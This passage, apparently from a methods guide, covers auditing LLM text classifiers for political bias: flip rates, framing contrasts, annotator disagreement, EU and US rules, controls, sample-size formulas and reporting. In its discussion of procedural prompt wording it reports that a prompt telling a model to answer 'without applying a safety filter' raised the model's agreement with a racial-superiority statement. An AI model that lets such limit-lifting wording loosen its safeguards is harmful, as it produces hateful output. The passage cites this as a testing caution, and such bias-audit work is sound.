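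Some researchers, such as Lohia (2022) in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, instead count a text as flipped if at least one of its changed versions gets a new label. The flip rate then rises with the number of versions tested. If each swap has an independent 5% chance of flipping a label, testing one swap per text gives a flip rate of 5%, and testing 20 gives 64%. Two studies' flip rates are therefore comparable only if they count flips in the same way.

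A flip rate also does not show which way the labels changed. A persona that makes a model harsher toward Democrats could have the same flip rate as one that makes it harsher toward Republicans.

### Comparing the effect of framing on two groups

The three criteria compare groups under a single prompt. Political framing raises a further question, which is whether a persona or party cue changes the labels more for one group than for another. The following contrast measures this:

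$$C=\left(m_{A}^{\text{framed}}-m_{A}^{\text{base}}\right)-\left(m_{B}^{\text{framed}}-m_{B}^{\text{base}}\right)$$

Here $m$ can be any rate, such as the false-positive rate, recall or the share of texts that get a given label. The contrast is the change in $m$ that the framing causes in group A minus the change it causes in group B.

The next table shows invented results for a model that checks 100 hateful and 100 harmless posts about each of two groups, first in the base condition and then with a persona.

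| Target group | Condition | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Share of all posts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Base | 80 | 20 | 50% | 80% |
| A | Persona | 80 | 30 | 55% | 75% |
| B | Base | 80 | 20 | 50% | 80% |
| B | Persona | 80 | 10 | 45% | 85% |
| Both | Base | 160 | 40 | 50% | 80% |
| Both | Persona | 160 | 40 | 50% | 80% |

With the persona, the model flags harmless posts about group A three times as often as those about group B. A test that only checked accuracy would miss this, because overall accuracy is 80% in both conditions.

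| Measure | Result | Does it detect the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Change in overall accuracy | 0 points | No |
| Gap in recall with the persona | 0 points | No |
| Gap in false-positive rates with the persona | 20 points | Yes |
| Gap in label rates with the persona | 10 points | Yes, but the gap is half as large |
| Flip rate, A / B | 5% / 5% | Only that labels changed |
| Contrast in false-positive rates | +20 points | Yes, and it attributes the gap to the persona |
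| Counterfactual gap | Unknown | Only a swap of the groups' names would tell |

If the persona changed no other labels, the flip rates are equal, because it added ten flags in group A and removed ten in group B.

A model can have equal label rates for two groups and still make more errors on one of them. Suppose the persona also made the model catch only 70 of the attacks on group A but 90 of those on group B. The model would then flag half of the posts about each group, and overall accuracy would still be 80%, but group A would have more missed attacks and more false alarms.

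An auditor needs the false-positive rates in each condition as well as the contrast, because the contrast alone doesn't show whether the model is fair or whether the framing made it less fair. If the base rates were 10% for group A and 30% for group B, and a persona moved both to 20%, the contrast would again be +20 points, even though the persona had removed the gap. If a persona left a large existing gap unchanged, the contrast would be zero.

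The contrast also depends on the scale. Suppose a persona doubles the odds of a false positive for both groups. A false-positive rate of 30% would rise to 46%, and one of 5% to 9.5%. The contrast is about 12 percentage points, even though the odds ratio is the same for both groups. Percentage points are the better measure of harm because they reflect how many extra posts the platform would remove. Odds ratios are more useful for testing whether the framing affects the model differently by group, which is why the earlier estimates of own-side protection used them.

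### When swapping a word should change the label

Counterfactual fairness requires the same label for both versions of a text, but sometimes the two versions deserve different labels. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" isn't, so a toxicity classifier should label them differently. Garg and colleagues call these asymmetric counterfactuals. Swapping political names can also change the correct label. "The minister is as honest as Nixon" is hostile to the minister, while "The minister is as honest as Lincoln" is praise.

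Forcing a model to treat such pairs alike can weaken its protection of the group that gets attacked more. Garg and colleagues looked at 83 comments that the original model classified correctly but the model with the strong training penalty got wrong. One of the researchers judged that the identity term legitimately mattered in 27 of them, but in none of the 20 comments that the penalty corrected.

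The researchers tried to avoid the problem by applying a penalty only to harmless comments, where a swap is less likely to create or remove an insult. This didn't work, because the model had learned to treat the identity terms as nearly interchangeable, and the counterfactual gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The researchers also warn that asymmetric pairs in sentiment classification may not divide so neatly by label.

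Swapping a single word can also make a sentence unnatural, as in Lohia's example of changing "Christ" to "Vishnu" in a sentence about a statue in a church. Changing related words as well makes the sentence more natural but can affect its meaning. To make the model's label change more often, Lohia also replaces some of the words that most influence the label with their opposites. One example turns "a polite white man" into "a rude black woman". A sentiment classifier should change its label when "polite" becomes "rude", so counting that change as unfair would overstate the bias.

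As with loaded wording, people should label both versions, ideally without knowing which is the original, so the auditor can drop pairs whose labels ought to differ.

### When annotators disagree along political lines

Calculating error rates requires gold labels, and annotators with different politics may disagree about what those labels should be. Researchers can keep one gold label for each text or accept several.

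The case for a single correct label is strongest when the label describes wording, as with the motions on the monarchy. A platform also has to apply one rule to everyone, because it either removes a post or leaves it up. If every viewpoint had its own gold label, a model that protected one political side could count as accurate from that side's viewpoint, and it would be hard to call any of its labels wrong.

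The case for accepting more than one label as correct is stronger when the label depends on people's values, as it often does with hate speech. Suppose three left-leaning and two right-leaning annotators label a set of posts, and the majority label becomes the gold label. Whenever the two groups disagree, the gold label is the one the left-leaning annotators chose. A classifier that always matched the gold label would get a perfect score while contradicting the right-leaning annotators on every post where the groups disagreed.

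Xia, Tang and Li (2026), in *Ideology as a Problem*, favour several answers. They argue that a model with a fixed political lean will underrepresent some annotators' viewpoints, and they propose a cheap way to fit a model's labels to a chosen annotator. Their method leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts its raw scores for "left", "centre" and "right" ($z_L$, $z_C$ and $z_R$):

$$\hat{z}_L=z_L-s-\tfrac{1}{2}g \qquad \hat{z}_C=z_C+\mu g \qquad \hat{z}_R=z_R+\mu s-\tfrac{1}{2}g$$

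The method calculates $s$ and $g$ for each text from the model's internal activity. A positive $s$ shifts the label from "left" toward "right", while $g$ shifts it toward "centre". The number $\mu$, between 0 and 1, limits how much the other scores rise. For example, suppose the raw scores are 2.0 for "left", 1.0 for "centre" and 0.5 for "right", so the label is "left". With $s=1$, $g=0.4$ and $\mu=0.5$, the scores become 0.8, 1.2 and 0.8, and the label changes to "centre".

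The researchers tested the method on MITweet, a collection of tweets with ideology labels on 12 political subjects. They fitted the adjustment using 20% of the labelled tweets for each subject. Accuracy rose from 44.9% to 65.9% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 47.0% to 66.8% for Llama 3 8B. Macro-F1 also rose, by 12 and 13 points.

However, the results are for the dataset's labels, not individual annotators' labels, so they don't show that the method can reproduce a particular person's judgement. The unadjusted Qwen model had labelled almost everything "left", whatever the gold label. Much of the improvement might have come from making "left" less likely for every text, and Xia and colleagues didn't test this possibility. A better test would fit the adjustment to one annotator's labels, then compare its accuracy on that person's labels with its accuracy on those of someone with different politics.

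Fitting a model to one annotator also doesn't settle whose labels a platform should use. For topic-level sentiment, a single reference answer is better if annotators from different political sides can agree on it. For hate speech, an auditor can calculate error rates separately against each side's labels. If both sets of labels show more false alarms for group A, the finding doesn't depend on which side is right. If the two sets disagree about which group gets more false alarms, the auditor should report both results, because an average would hide the disagreement.

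The flip rate and the contrast in label rates don't depend on gold labels, so even when there is no agreement on the correct labels, they can show that a persona changed a model's treatment of two groups, but not whether the change was an improvement.

### Political opinion in European law

Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds that include political opinion. The Charter binds EU institutions, and national authorities when they implement EU law. An authority that used a politically biased classifier to screen applications under an EU programme could therefore face a legal challenge. The Charter's effect on private companies is less certain. Article 21 also doesn't specify a statistical test, so it doesn't establish which of the three criteria a classifier should meet.

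Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from processing especially sensitive personal data unless an exception applies, such as when the person has given explicit consent or has clearly made the information public. The notes to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* list political opinions among the protected categories, along with health, religion and ethnic origin.

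These rules apply to information about identifiable people, so they cover a list of real users and their politics but not a test that uses invented sentences about parties. A classifier that labels a named user's posts as for or against a party may also create data that the rules cover. Article 9 limits what an organisation can do with political data, but doesn't require a classifier to be equally accurate for people with different political opinions.

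This makes some fairness tests difficult, because an auditor can't compare errors on conservatives' and progressives' posts without knowing who the conservatives and progressives are. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, now has a provision for this. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a, which allows organisations to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary. It replaces Article 10(5), which covered only providers of "high-risk" systems. The new article also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems. They have to meet all of these conditions:

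- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it with measures such as pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or has access to the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
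- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data.

The first condition favours word-substitution tests, which can use invented sentences. An auditor who wants to compare error rates by the author's politics would have to explain why such tests are not enough. The ban on access by other parties could also make it hard to hire an outside auditor or to send users' political views to another company's language model.

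Article 4a gives permission but, outside high-risk systems, explicitly creates no duty to look for bias. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines for these systems have moved to 2027 and 2028. A tool that screens job applicants by their posts could be high-risk, but one that only measures the tone of news coverage is unlikely to be. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so academic researchers may have to rely on the GDPR's exceptions.

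The data rules may change again under a separate proposal that would let organisations use personal data to develop and operate AI without first asking for consent. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that EU governments agreed their position on the wider data package on 21 October. The AI measure was still a proposal in late November, according to *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026).

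### Political neutrality in AI that the US government buys

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, tells US federal agencies to require two principles in their contracts for language models. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires nonpartisan tools, and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

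The exception matters for persona prompts. An agency employee who tells a model to label posts as a conservative would has asked for the political judgement, but a vendor that hides the same instruction in the model's settings could violate the principle. A preference for some politicians' names that the model learned from its training text is harder to classify, because the developer may not have intended it.

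The memo sets no maximum error gap. It suggests that agencies wanting more evidence could ask vendors for their bias tests, such as prompt pairs on political topics. These pairs resemble a test of counterfactual fairness, but they would miss unequal error rates in the texts an agency labels. The memo excludes national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

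The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, has since adopted a contract clause with different wording. EPIC, a privacy group, and three other organisations had urged the GSA to drop the "unbiased AI principles", which EPIC (2026) describes as ill-defined. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final version mostly drops them. The clause requires "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective, and lets the government test them for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". Contractors have seven days to report a material change that significantly increases bias.

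The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says that the clause covers language models that process government data and that formal rulemaking will follow. A classifier that an agency buys to sort public comments could fall under it. But "ideological content" is an awkward standard for a model that answers only "positive" or "negative", because a political lean may be visible only across thousands of labels. The agency would still have to choose which groups to compare and how large a gap to accept.

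## How to design the audit

The EU rules and the US contract clause let the auditor choose which groups to compare and how large a gap to accept. Suppose an agency uses a language model to label public comments as for or against proposed rules. The agency wants to know whether political framing changes the labels, and whether it changes them more for some groups or topics than for others.

### Fix the task and the prompt

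The auditor starts by copying the classifier as the agency runs it, including the model version, the system prompt, the label definitions and the software that reads the answer, because small settings can matter. Debevc and colleagues found that turning on the reasoning mode of Qwen models moved their economic position on the Political Compass Test an average of 0.33 points to the left and made it vary less between prompts. The two modes also used different generation settings, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Running a model at lower numerical precision, which saves memory, had little effect on the larger models.

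If the agency's prompt is ambiguous, the auditor should test it unchanged. A prompt that asks whether a comment is "positive" without naming a target may lead the model to give an opinion, which is a fault in the agency's system. The auditor can then test whether a clearer prompt fixes the problem, using the same comments.

Before seeing any results, the auditor should also write down the largest acceptable gap. In the example, this might be a difference of five percentage points between two groups in how much a framing changes their error rates.

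### Choose framings that could really occur

Political information can reach the classifier through the system prompt, a user's message or the text itself. At the agency, a comment may be signed by a local party branch, and an employee may write "illegal immigrants" in the instruction. A persona is worth testing only if someone could add one. An audit of a public chatbot needs a wider range of framings because its users can type anything.

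The system prompt is worth testing separately because the people it affects usually can't see it. The model's developer and the company that deploys the model can each add instructions there, often without seeing the other's. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether information about the user has a different effect in the system prompt than in the user's message. They told six commercial models from 2024, in one place or the other, that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, nine of them political. A control condition left this information out. The models then described all 50 groups, and a sentiment classifier scored how negative each description was.

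For five of the six models, the descriptions varied more with the user's identity when the system prompt stated it than when the user's message did. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists fairly neutrally when a user's message said "I am" a socialist, but wrote that they maintain a status quo that exploits workers when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist. The sixth model, GPT-4o-mini, showed almost no difference between the two.

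However, the two versions differed in wording as well as position. The user's message only stated the identity, while the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", which could explain much of the difference in results. The study measured written descriptions and priority rankings, so it doesn't show what happens to classification labels. Audits should cover system prompts, as Neumann and colleagues argue, but to measure the effect of position, an auditor should put exactly the same sentence in both places.

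### Build matched items

For each topic, the auditor needs at least one text in favour and one against. Opposing texts help show whether the model's threshold has shifted or its labels reflect a role's opinion. For each group, the auditor needs versions of the same text that differ only in the group's name.

A swap meant to change one attribute can easily change others. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, tested 18 models that grade call-centre staff by answering yes-or-no questions about transcripts. To illustrate a change of gender, they replace "Michael" with "Priya", which also changes the apparent ethnicity. Similarly, replacing Angela Merkel with Donald Trump changes the politician's sex, country and fame as well as party.

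The auditor also has to check that the altered texts keep their meaning. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 compare each altered transcript with the original. It rejected 20% of the changes to ethnicity and religion, and people who checked the remaining transcripts agreed that at least 98% kept their meaning. But Claude Sonnet 4 was also one of the 18 models tested, and it had the lowest flip rate. It may have removed some of the pairs on which it would have changed its own verdict. It would be better to filter the pairs with a model that isn't being audited, then have people label both versions.

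Matched texts can't show whether the classifier makes more mistakes on one group's real comments than on another's. To measure that, the auditor needs a random sample of real comments from each group, with human labels.

### Choose the controls

A label can change for reasons unrelated to politics, so the auditor needs to compare the effect of the political edit with the effects of other edits. The numbers in this table are invented.

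| Condition | Labels that differ from the first base run | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, run again | 2% | 0 |
| Harmless rewording | 6% | −1 |
| Librarian persona | 12% | −4 |
| Centrist persona | 14% | −5 |
| Left-wing persona | 22% | −11 |

The model loses 11 points with the left-wing persona, five with the centrist persona, and four with the librarian persona. About six points of the loss therefore appear only when the persona takes a side. This subtraction is approximate, because the effects may not simply add up. Without the centrist and librarian controls, the auditor would attribute all 11 points to left-wing politics.

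**Running the same prompt twice** measures random variation in the model's answers. In the call-centre study, the researchers changed 13 kinds of detail, including the employee's identity, background information about the call and the employee's style of speech. The table shows the average flip rate over all 13, next to the flip rate from running the same model on the same transcript again.

| Model | Flips after a change | Flips on repetition |
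|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.41% | 1.33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.88% | 9.00% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.57% | 0.00% |

The last column shows that most of DeepSeek-R1's flips could be random variation, while none of Claude 3.5 Haiku's appear to be. The two models look almost equally sensitive in the other columns.

Subtracting one column from the other still doesn't give the size of the effect. Suppose that a model answers "positive" to a text with probability $p$ in the base condition and $q$ with the framing, and that each run is independent. Two base runs then differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two framed runs with probability $2q(1-q)$. A base run and a framed run differ with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. Subtracting the average of the first two from the third gives:

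$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-\left[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\right]=(p-q)^2$$

If a framing raises the probability of a "yes" from 50% to 60%, the flip rate exceeds the repeat rate by only one percentage point. DeepSeek-R1's excess of 1.88 points would fit a change of about 14 points in that probability if every item moved by the same amount. An auditor should repeat both the base prompt and the framed prompt, and report the change in the share of positive labels alongside the flip rate.

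**A harmless rewording** shows whether any small edit would have changed the label. The repeat run can't show this for a model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gave the same answer every time it was run on the same text. Across the 18 models, changing the employee's gender flipped 6.78% of verdicts, and making the employee's speech more or less formal flipped 7.07%. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues conclude that the models handle differences in style well, but the gender swap had no more effect than an edit that should not matter, so the gender figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias. For ethnicity, adding cultural expressions to the name change raised the rate from 6.02% to 9.71%, although this also changed more of the text.

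Even procedural sentences in a prompt can change the model's answers. One prompt that Debevc and colleagues tested told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In chat mode, it increased agreement with a statement about racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on a four-step scale. A rewording should leave the question, the labels and the standard for choosing between them unchanged.

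**A non-political persona of equal length** controls for the effects of a longer prompt and of playing any role. It should match the political persona's structure as well as its length. If the political persona has three sentences about values, a librarian persona should also have three, perhaps on quiet, order and careful records. Many occupations have political associations, so the auditor should use several non-political personas with different occupations and average the results.

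**A centrist persona** adds political language without taking a side. If it changes the labels as much as a left- or right-wing persona does, the cause is probably the mention of politics rather than a particular ideology. It is only a partial control, as it was in the experiment on debate topics, so it can't replace the librarian persona.

Party cues need similar controls. The auditor can compare "We Greens" with the name of a non-political organisation, such as a hiking club, and with an invented party. The club shows how much naming any source changes the label, and the invented party shows how much more the label changes when the source is called a "party".

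### Sample prompt configurations

The format of a prompt can determine whether a model looks biased. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with two established fairness tests. BBQ measures social stereotypes in answers to multiple-choice questions, and Difference-Awareness measures whether a model recognises when groups should be treated differently. The researchers listed the answers in 11 ways, such as with letters, numbers or bullets, and asked for the answer either before or after the reasons. They ran each of the 22 combinations five times.

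For each model and category of question, they then calculated how much of the variation in the fairness score came from the prompt format.

| Score | Median share due to format | 10th to 90th percentile | Significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, clear context | 55% | 30–83% | 106 of 117 |
| BBQ, ambiguous context | 61% | 18–90% | 95 of 117 |
| Difference-awareness | 90% | 65–98% | 103 of 104 |
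| Context-awareness | 85% | 52–97% | 101 of 104 |

A share of 90% doesn't mean that format matters more than the choice of model or the group in question, because the only other source of variation in each calculation was random differences between repeated runs. With 22 formats and 110 scores, format would account for about 19% of the variation on average even if it had no effect. The medians are far above this, which is good evidence that format affects the scores.

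Changing the format can change an audit's conclusion. For GLM 4.7 Flash, the size of the BBQ score for physical appearance ranged from 0.002 to 0.122 across formats, where zero means no bias and one is the maximum. An auditor could therefore report a noticeable bias with one format and none with another. Tang and colleagues also point out that the largest score was 57 times the smallest and had the opposite sign, but that ratio exaggerates the difference because the smallest score was almost zero. Models also often moved between the top and bottom of the rankings as the format changed.

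A classifier answers a fixed question every time the agency uses it, so the audit shouldn't follow Tang and colleagues' conclusion that researchers should move away from fixed questions and observe how models behave in conversations. The main result should come from the agency's own prompt, because that prompt produces the labels that affect people. The auditor should then sample perhaps 20 other wordings and formats, using Latin hypercube sampling or a similar method, to see whether the result depends on details that the agency might later change. If users write their own prompts, the main result should come from a sample of prompts that resemble theirs.

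Each sampled configuration should appear in every condition. If the base prompt uses letters and the persona prompt uses numbers, the auditor can't tell which difference changed the label. The same runs also provide the rewording control, because the auditor can compare labels across configurations within the base condition.

### Work out how many topics the audit needs

The number of topics matters more than the number of prompts if the agency wants a conclusion about topics in general. Suppose that a persona changes accuracy by a different amount on each topic, and that these changes have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of $\delta$ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the audit needs about this many topics:

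$$T=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If $\sigma$ is 0.3 and $\delta$ is 0.1, or 10 percentage points, the audit needs about 71 topics. Detecting a five-point change takes four times as many, about 283. With 30 topics, the audit would have 80% power only for changes of at least 15 points. Since the 0.3 is an assumption, the auditor should run a pilot to estimate $\sigma$ and recalculate. If $\sigma$ were 0.4, detecting a 10-point change would take about 126 topics.

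An audit that compares two kinds of topic, such as economic and social, needs about 141 topics of each kind. The difference between two averages has twice the variance of one average, so each kind needs twice as many topics as it would take to detect a single average change of the same size. The total is therefore four times as large.

A matched design can reduce this number. If every topic has a version for each party, the auditor can calculate the difference between parties within each topic. When those differences also have a standard deviation of 0.3, about 71 topics are enough to detect a 10-point contrast.

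The formula assumes that the auditor measures the change on each topic exactly. In practice, a few prompts give only a rough measurement. Suppose that differences between prompts add a variance of 0.26 to each single measurement, the value implied by the invented figures used earlier for the 30 debate topics. If each topic gets its own random configurations, the requirement for detecting a 10-point change becomes:

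| Configurations per topic | Topics needed | Labels per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 275 | 275 |
| 5 | 112 | 560 |
| 20 | 81 | 1,620 |
| 300 | 72 | 21,600 |

Going from one configuration per topic to 20 reduces the number of topics needed by 194. Going from 20 to 300 reduces it by only nine more and takes more than 13 times as many labels. If new topics are easy to find, a few configurations per topic are enough. If every topic needs expensive human work, around 20 is a reasonable compromise.

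### Analyse by topic

The simplest sound analysis is to average the change over all prompts for each topic, then treat the topics as the sample. With 30 topics and 300 prompts, each condition has 9,000 labels. Treating those labels as independent would make the interval about eight times too narrow, because the standard error for a change in accuracy would be about 0.007 instead of the 0.055 found under the assumptions above.

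A mixed model does the same job while using all the labels. It is a regression in which some effects vary from topic to topic. For topic $t$ and configuration $c$, the auditor could fit:

$$\log\frac{P(y_{tc}=1)}{P(y_{tc}=0)}=\beta_0+\beta_1F+\beta_2G+\beta_3FG+u_t+v_tF+w_c$$

$y=1$ means a correct label, $F$ is 1 with the framing and 0 without it, and $G$ is 1 for economic topics and 0 for social ones. The term $u_t$ lets some topics be harder than others, $v_t$ lets the framing affect some topics more than others, and $w_c$ lets some configurations be more accurate than others. Leaving out $v_t$ is a common mistake that makes the results look more certain than they are, as does treating every label as independent evidence.

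The auditor is mainly interested in $\beta_3$, which measures whether the framing affects the two kinds of topic differently. If $\beta_3$ is −0.5, the framing's odds ratio for a correct label is 0.61 times as large for economic topics as for social ones. The auditor should also convert this to percentage points.

The unit of analysis depends on the claim. If an agency only ever collects comments on one rule, the individual comments are the sample, and the result applies only to that rule. In an experiment that puts politicians' names into sentences, both the names and the sentences are samples from larger sets, so the statistical model needs random effects for both.

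An audit also makes many comparisons at once. Five framings and ten target groups make 50, and at the 5% level chance alone would produce two or three significant results. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Tang and colleagues used, limits the expected share of findings that are false. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position $i$ with a limit of $0.05\,i/m$. The comparison with the largest p-value at or below its limit counts as a finding, and so do all comparisons with smaller p-values.

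For example, five comparisons might give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. Their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three are significant. Without a correction, the fourth would be too. The stricter Bonferroni correction uses a limit of 0.01 for all five and would keep only the first. It suits an audit in which even one false accusation would do serious harm. With either correction, the auditor should name the most important comparison in advance and keep it separate from the exploratory ones.

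### Spend the budget where it matters

Model calls are usually a small part of the cost. An audit with 81 topics, two opposing texts for each, 20 configurations and six conditions needs 19,440 labels. At 300 tokens per prompt and an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, the prompts would cost about $12. A model that writes out its reasoning would cost more. The 162 texts also need human labels. Five annotators who each spend half a minute per text would need almost seven hours in total, not counting the time to write and check the texts.

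Calls matter more when the auditor is an outsider with limited access, or when the audit has to run again after every model update. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, developed a method called BAFA for choosing which texts to send. It estimates the gap in AUC between two groups in four steps:

1. Send the classifier a small, balanced set of texts and record its scores.
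2. Train two small language models to reproduce those scores approximately. One makes the gap between the groups as large as possible, and the other makes it as small as possible. The true gap probably lies between the two.
3. Find the texts on which the two small models disagree most, and send those to the classifier next.
4. Repeat until the range is narrow enough.

The table compares how many queries BAFA and ordinary stratified sampling each needed before their average error fell to a given level. Stratified sampling draws texts at random from each group.

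| Classifier | Allowed error in the AUC gap | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech model | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech model | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving, in the first row, comes from a model that the researchers had deliberately made biased. With GPT-4.1-mini, a more realistic test, the saving was about fivefold at the strict level and small at the looser one. For GPT-4.1-mini, BAFA was also less accurate than ordinary sampling for roughly the first 100 queries, and its range contained the true gap less reliably than for the hate-speech model.

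BAFA needs a gold label and a group label for every text it might choose, so it doesn't reduce the human work. It also needs a numerical score from the classifier and a lot of computing to retrain the small models. It measures a gap between groups under one prompt, so an auditor would have to adapt it to measure the effect of a framing. For the agency, random sampling is simpler and probably cheap enough. BAFA makes more sense for a regulator or a charity that has a large labelled collection but can send only a few hundred queries.

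### Publish enough for others to check

An average over all texts can hide opposite effects on two groups, so the report should give results for each group and topic. For each condition it should include:

- the number of topics and texts, and the share with each gold label
- recall, false-positive rate, AUC and the share of texts that received each label
- the flip rate, with the repeat and rewording rates next to it
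- the contrast between groups, with a 95% interval
- the cutoff for each label and the share of refusals or unusable answers

The auditor should also publish every prompt in full, including the system prompt and the personas, along with the model version, the settings and the date. If the agency can't release its system prompt, an outside reviewer should at least be able to inspect it. Publishing the test texts makes the audit easier to repeat, but future models may then be trained on them. Withholding some of the texts for the next audit reduces that problem.

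Hartmann and colleagues recommend reporting an interval instead of a simple pass or fail, and declaring a violation only if the whole interval lies above the limit. Suppose the limit is five points. A contrast of eight points with an interval from six to ten is a violation, and a contrast of two points with an interval from one to three is within the limit. A contrast of four points with an interval from −2 to 10 isn't statistically significant, but the auditor should call it inconclusive and add topics, because the interval includes values on both sides of the limit. If such results counted as passes, the easiest way to pass would be to run a very small audit.

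If the audit finds a violation, the auditor should run the same items again after the agency has tried to fix it. Telling the model to be fair may not be enough. In the call-centre study, such instructions changed the flip rates of eight models by between −4.2 and +0.3 points, and most of the flips remained. If the task doesn't need the party name or persona, removing it is a more direct remedy.

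### Tests that model developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's uses questions with different political slants, and Anthropic's uses pairs of requests from opposing sides. In both, a language model grades the written replies for qualities such as balance and willingness to engage. Neither test has the model being tested label a text that someone else wrote, so neither measures classification. Other developers' tests may measure it, and companies may have unpublished tests that do.

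A good score on such a test is therefore little help to the agency. The tests also use prompts that the developer chose, and the agency's system prompt may add a framing that the developer never saw.

Developers could extend their tests fairly easily, because they already have matched requests on many political topics and could turn them into short texts for and against each position. The model would label every text both with a party name or persona added and without one, and people would supply the gold labels. Buyers would then have a baseline for the model, though each buyer would still need to test its own prompt.
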